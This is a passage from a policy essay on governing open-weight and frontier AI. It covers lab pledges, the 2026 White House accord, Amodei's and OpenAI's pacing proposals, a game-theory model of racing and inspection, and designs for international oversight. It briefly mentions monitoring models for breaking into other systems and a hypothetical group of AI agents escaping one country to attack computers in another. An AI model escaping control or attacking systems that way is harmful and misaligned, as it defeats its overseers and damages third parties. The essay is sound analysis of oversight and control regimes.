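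The bargain works only if the laboratories need the protection, and officials doubt that they do. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argued that the law already permits legitimate safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both and reports that the department is considering new guidance. If the department issues clear guidance without asking for anything in return, laboratories will have less reason to trade their weights for protection.

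On the other side, Just Security reports that company lawyers are too unsure of the law to let researchers contact their counterparts at other laboratories. Lawfare notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, possibly because they feared regulators. Laboratories would evidently value legal certainty, but perhaps not enough to supply their models regularly in exchange for it.

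A schedule is also hard to combine with a safety test. Evaluators would be under pressure to pass a model that customers were expecting, while a laboratory that feared distillation might want its model to fail. The rules could address the second problem by requiring the laboratory to publish the strongest version that passes.

The Manhattan Institute accepts that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and it considers this range narrow. The range may be even narrower, because Chinese open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months on hacking, and American releases could trail by no more than about that if they were to compete. In October 2026, that would have meant publishing something close to Mythos Preview.

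*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes requiring laboratories to publish models a small fraction of the size of their best ones, after a set delay. Such models should pass a safety test more easily and would be useful to researchers, but few businesses would choose them over Kimi K3. The Manhattan Institute's exchange is the better competition policy, but its safety benefits would come mostly from the laboratories' cooperation, which the government might be able to get without the exchange.

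### If one capable developer stays outside

Z.ai and Moonshot already publish strong models without taking part in any of these American schemes. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as far behind the best closed models in safety.

| Scheme | What one outside developer does to it |
|---|---|
| Staged release | Ends the useful delay as soon as its own model is as good |
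| Structured access and tiered release | Gives misusers an alternative, except for abilities it cannot yet match |
| Screened biological tools | Undermines control of the tool, but DNA suppliers can still refuse orders |
| Licences with use limits | Attracts users who dislike the limits |
| Duties on hosting sites | Comes under the same checks on those sites, but can publish elsewhere |
| Foundation rules | Is unaffected, since the rules cover only the foundation's own versions |
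| Early access for defenders | Limits how long the head start lasts |

The benefits of early access last longest, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whoever publishes the next model. Early access would be worth providing even if no other developer cooperated. DNA screening is also useful as long as most people who want synthetic DNA have to buy it from a supplier that screens. Schemes that control access to a model help only for the months before an outsider catches up, and they help more if defenders use that time.

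Mandatory testing has the same problem as tiered release. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

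## Agreements between laboratories and between states

If testing works only when every country takes part, rival companies and governments need to make promises to one another. Both made several such promises in the second half of 2026. Most of the companies' promises came from American firms, and none carries a penalty for breaking it.

### What the laboratories have promised

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, that the world might then need to buy time, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that research. By early August the statement had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026).

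The signers wanted tools for slowing automated research to be available, without necessarily wanting to use them now. They also disagreed about these tools, as the comments described in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* show. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Many senior people signed, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, but they did not commit their companies to anything.

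On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team is to check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor is to check it again, and a committee of independent directors is to receive the reports.

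*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. The text contains no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the text does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. An auditor hired by the company might still find sloppy work, but the company could look for a lenient one.

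Amodei wants binding rules. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step straight away. On 30 November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for a law based on five principles. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

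- **Risk assessment:** a company would assess a new frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally, as well as at release.
- **Testing:** government agencies or licensed testers would examine it, and regulators could block its training, internal use or release.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would have access much like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
- **A speed limit:** for 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work.
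- **Pacing:** an agency would set capability thresholds that a model could pass only if safety had improved to match.

The plan applies only to frontier companies and gives no values for the thresholds. It does not call for a pause, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for people to control, and he has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

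A few hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a shorter proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. Progress would be measured mainly by perplexity, alongside other tests. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do.

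| Document | Who is bound | Duties | Checks | Penalties | Open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Nobody | None; it asks the government for tools | None | None | Staff of Meta, Google and OpenAI signed, as individuals |
| White House accord, September | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls and board oversight | Internal team and outside auditor | None | Google, Meta and OpenAI are inside |
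| Amodei's plan, November | Nobody yet; Anthropic has taken some steps itself | Risk assessment, waiting period, limits tied to safety | Official tests and embedded evaluators | Regulators could block a model | None has adopted the plan |
| Altman and Brockman's limits, November | Nobody yet | Proof of safeguards before passing a limit | Perplexity and other tests | None named | OpenAI proposes them |

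The companies that publish the strongest open-weight models, such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, have signed none of these. The accord does cover some developers of open models, since Google, Meta and OpenAI have all published open weights. But its four duties concern training and deployment in general, and none requires a model to pass a test before its weights are published. A company could fulfil all four and still publish a model that others could easily make dangerous. Five of the six companies had also signed the industry letter against premature restrictions on open models, so they probably did not see the accord as such a restriction.

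### Signatures and costly actions

A signature has some value as proof that a person publicly accepted a text on a particular day. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the staff letter partly to create common knowledge, so that everyone concerned about the race would know that the others were too. Signing also makes it harder for a chief executive to dismiss the danger later.

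A signature proves little about what the signer will do. Elon Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause and then started an AI company. He replied to Amodei's first essay in September 2026 with "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly does not treat as support for any specific policy. Altman went further and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators.

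A breach is easier to prove when the promise is precise. The biologists' 1974 letter named two kinds of experiment to avoid, so a colleague could have caught a signer doing one. The accord's standard is "robust" controls, so a company accused of breaking it could nearly always reply that its controls were robust enough.

Actions that cost money are better evidence. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Each acted without a promise from its rivals. But outsiders can't tell how much either lost by waiting, and Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

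Embedded evaluators could in principle settle such questions. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the idea, but he reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access that companies promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that written risk assessments would restrain a company that wanted to game them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its own decisions. If the company most vocal in asking for regulation treats a legal filing this way, regulators should expect worse from companies that are reluctant to be regulated.

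### What governments have agreed

The United States and China matter most because they have the leading closed and open models, respectively. At a summit in Beijing in 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi signalled interest in AI "guardrails" and agreed to further talks between their governments. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in The Wire China that American media listed the misuse of open-source tools among the planned subjects, though neither government has confirmed this. In September, around the time of a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

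The year's talks have produced a hotline but no obligation on either government to stop a company from training or publishing anything. The hotline is useful if a group of agents escapes from one country and attacks computers in another.

Chinese officials have some reason to be wary of the limits that Americans propose. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) reports that China has voiced concern that the calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to keep it from catching up. Amodei's plan does little to remove that suspicion, because it combines cooperation on safety with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres.

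Loke and Casper think open-weight models are the best subject for a first agreement between the United States and China. Each side could download and test the other's published models, so neither would have to trust the other's reports or admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories. Both governments also want open models to thrive, and a disaster caused by one of these models would damage the whole field. A think tank linked to the Chinese government has already examined 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks, and the American testing centre CAISI has examined DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper would begin with a technical working group and leave a treaty for later.

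This argument about verification is good but has a serious gap. Testers can download a model only once everyone else can. They could prove that a company had published something too dangerous, but neither government could take it back. Testers also can't tell from the weights what the company is keeping private or how much compute it used.

A developer could close part of the gap by giving both countries' testers the weights a few weeks before publication. A company that is about to publish its weights anyway would lose only a little time, whereas the developer of a closed model would be handing a rival its most valuable secret. Moonshot left eleven days between announcing Kimi K3 and publishing it, so a short wait is evidently tolerable, but testers would probably need longer than that for a serious attempt to make a model dangerous through fine-tuning. Early access would not resolve Loke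 and Casper's other worry, that each side might use safety standards to hurt the other's industry.

In September more than 30 countries, most of them European, signed a call led by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. They want mandatory tests before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. They also want to explore a new international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when models cross a capability threshold (Komaitis, 2026, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*). Few leading developers are based in these countries, so most signers would influence developers mainly by controlling access to their markets.

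China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It now has 29 founding members. The members are states, so the organisation could affect Z.ai or Moonshot only through rules that China's government chose to apply to them. But China is the main home of open-weight development, and it leads this body while a mostly European group is asking for another. If the two bodies set separate standards, developers could choose the easier set.

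### A race between two developers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard problem from game theory to describe the companies' position. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The invented points below show how well each developer does overall, counting both profit and the danger of an accident, with A's points first.

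| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both developers would rather restrain together (4 points each) than race together (2 each). But if B restrains, A gets 5 by racing instead of 4, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason in the same way, so they both race and end up with 2 points each. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, described this situation when he signed the staff letter. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes him as writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

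A promise alone changes none of these numbers. Inspection does. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race with probability p, early enough for the other developer to start racing as well. Someone who cheats then expects

5 × (1 − p) + 2 × p = 5 − 3p

points. Restraint is worth 4, so cheating on a partner who keeps the agreement stops paying once p is more than one third. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a cheat expects 3.5 points. The victim expects 1 point instead of 0, because half the time it learns of the race soon enough to respond.

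This still leaves a problem of trust. If A expects B to race, A should race too, since racing would earn it 2 points rather than 1. Either of two further measures could remove this problem. Governments could bar any developer caught by inspectors from markets worth 3 points, which would make the expected loss from racing 1.5 points. Or they could offer shared benefits worth 1.5 points, such as computing time or early access to tools for repairing software, to any developer that does not break the agreement first.

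| Arrangement | A's points if B restrains | A's points if B races | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises only | Restrain 4, race 5 | Restrain 0, race 2 | Race |
| Inspection that catches half of cheats | Restrain 4, race 3.5 | Restrain 1, race 2 | Do whatever B does |
| Inspection and loss of markets | Restrain 4, race 2 | Restrain 1, race 0.5 | Restrain |
| Inspection and shared benefits | Restrain 5.5, race 3.5 | Restrain 2.5, race 2 | Restrain |

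How much of each measure is necessary depends on the numbers in the table, and nobody knows the real ones. A company that expects to win the whole market might value a successful race at 50 points instead of 5, and inspectors would then have to catch nearly everyone who races. The table also leaves out harm to people outside the two companies, which is the main reason for governments to get involved.

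The measures work differently on developers of open models. Inspecting a published model is easy, but excluding its developer from a market is a weaker threat when users such as Airbnb have never paid that developer. The developer would still lose some revenue from its own online services, and probably some standing with investors.

Shared benefits look more promising, and the one Chinese developers most obviously lack is computing power. American officials are understandably reluctant to supply it, since the same chips would help a developer race. Renting out computing power would be safer than supplying chips, because the supplier can cut off a customer who breaks the agreement. But Amodei would restrict this kind of access. A government can't offer China's developers computing power as a reward for restraint while denying it to them unconditionally, so it has to decide which policy does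 more for safety.

The two-developer case is also much simpler than reality. With ten developers, each has to trust nine others, and one that stays outside can spoil the arrangement for the rest. In September 2026, the legislators behind three state AI laws called on all the frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). By the reasoning above, mutual agreement is a start, but a sensible company would not rely on it without inspectors and some consequence for cheating.

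### Three designs for a lasting regime

A central agency is the oldest of the current proposals. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, written in 2023 by Altman, Brockman and their colleague Ilya Sutskever, suggested one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how the developer could deploy its systems. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. Altman and Brockman named an enforcer in 2023, when the danger was distant, but did not name one in November 2026.

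The design suits a world in which a handful of companies can build the most dangerous systems, but it suits open models only for a while. If the threshold stayed fixed, open models would reach it some months after the closed ones, and the agency would then have to decide whether a developer could publish. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because uranium, unlike a published model, can't be copied.

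Komaitis argues against a single overseer for AI, and would instead build up national and regional testing institutes and connect them through common methods, accreditation and secure ways to exchange findings. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a failure in a local language that an evaluator in California would miss. The internet is a precedent, since no one organisation runs it. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries hand out network addresses, and ICANN coordinates names. Internet security developed in a similar way. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, separate emergency teams grew up in many countries and industries, and in 1990 they created a forum called FIRST to share what they learned.

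Such a network could start work at once, particularly on open models, which every institute can download. It would also make governments less dependent on what the companies tell them. Komaitis admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, but the two differ more in the incentive to follow shared rules. A computer network that ignores the internet's standards can't exchange data with the others, so it benefits from following them even if somebody else does not. A developer that skips a safety test suffers no comparable loss unless a government or a customer imposes one. The network of institutes would be good at discovering that a developer was racing, but it would have to leave the response to others.

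The strictest design is a treaty proposed by MIRI, the institute that published the Asilomar case study. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards AI far beyond human ability. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it where inspectors could check its use.

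These limits would affect much of open development. The larger Apertus model took more than six times the permitted compute, so the Swiss institutes could not legally train another like it. Last winter's leading Chinese open-weight models would also have been illegal. Covenant-72B took about half the permitted compute, so it would have been lawful under supervision. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 H100s, so anyone running it on those chips would have to register. A hobbyist fine-tuning a small model on one graphics card would not have to. Each of the eight-chip machines that trained INTELLECT-1 was also below the limit, so inspectors would need to notice when the owners linked them together.

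MIRI's treaty is the only one of the three designs that deals seriously with small groups of chips, but it also forbids a great deal of harmless work. A university would have to give up training even models well behind the best ones. That may be worthwhile if superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, but states less convinced of the danger have little reason to join. MIRI accepts that the political will does not yet exist.

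Better training methods would also weaken the treaty, as they weaken any fixed compute threshold. MIRI would therefore prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but to enforce the research ban they would have to monitor what specialists read, write and discuss. Some of the published methods they would be looking for already run on a laptop.
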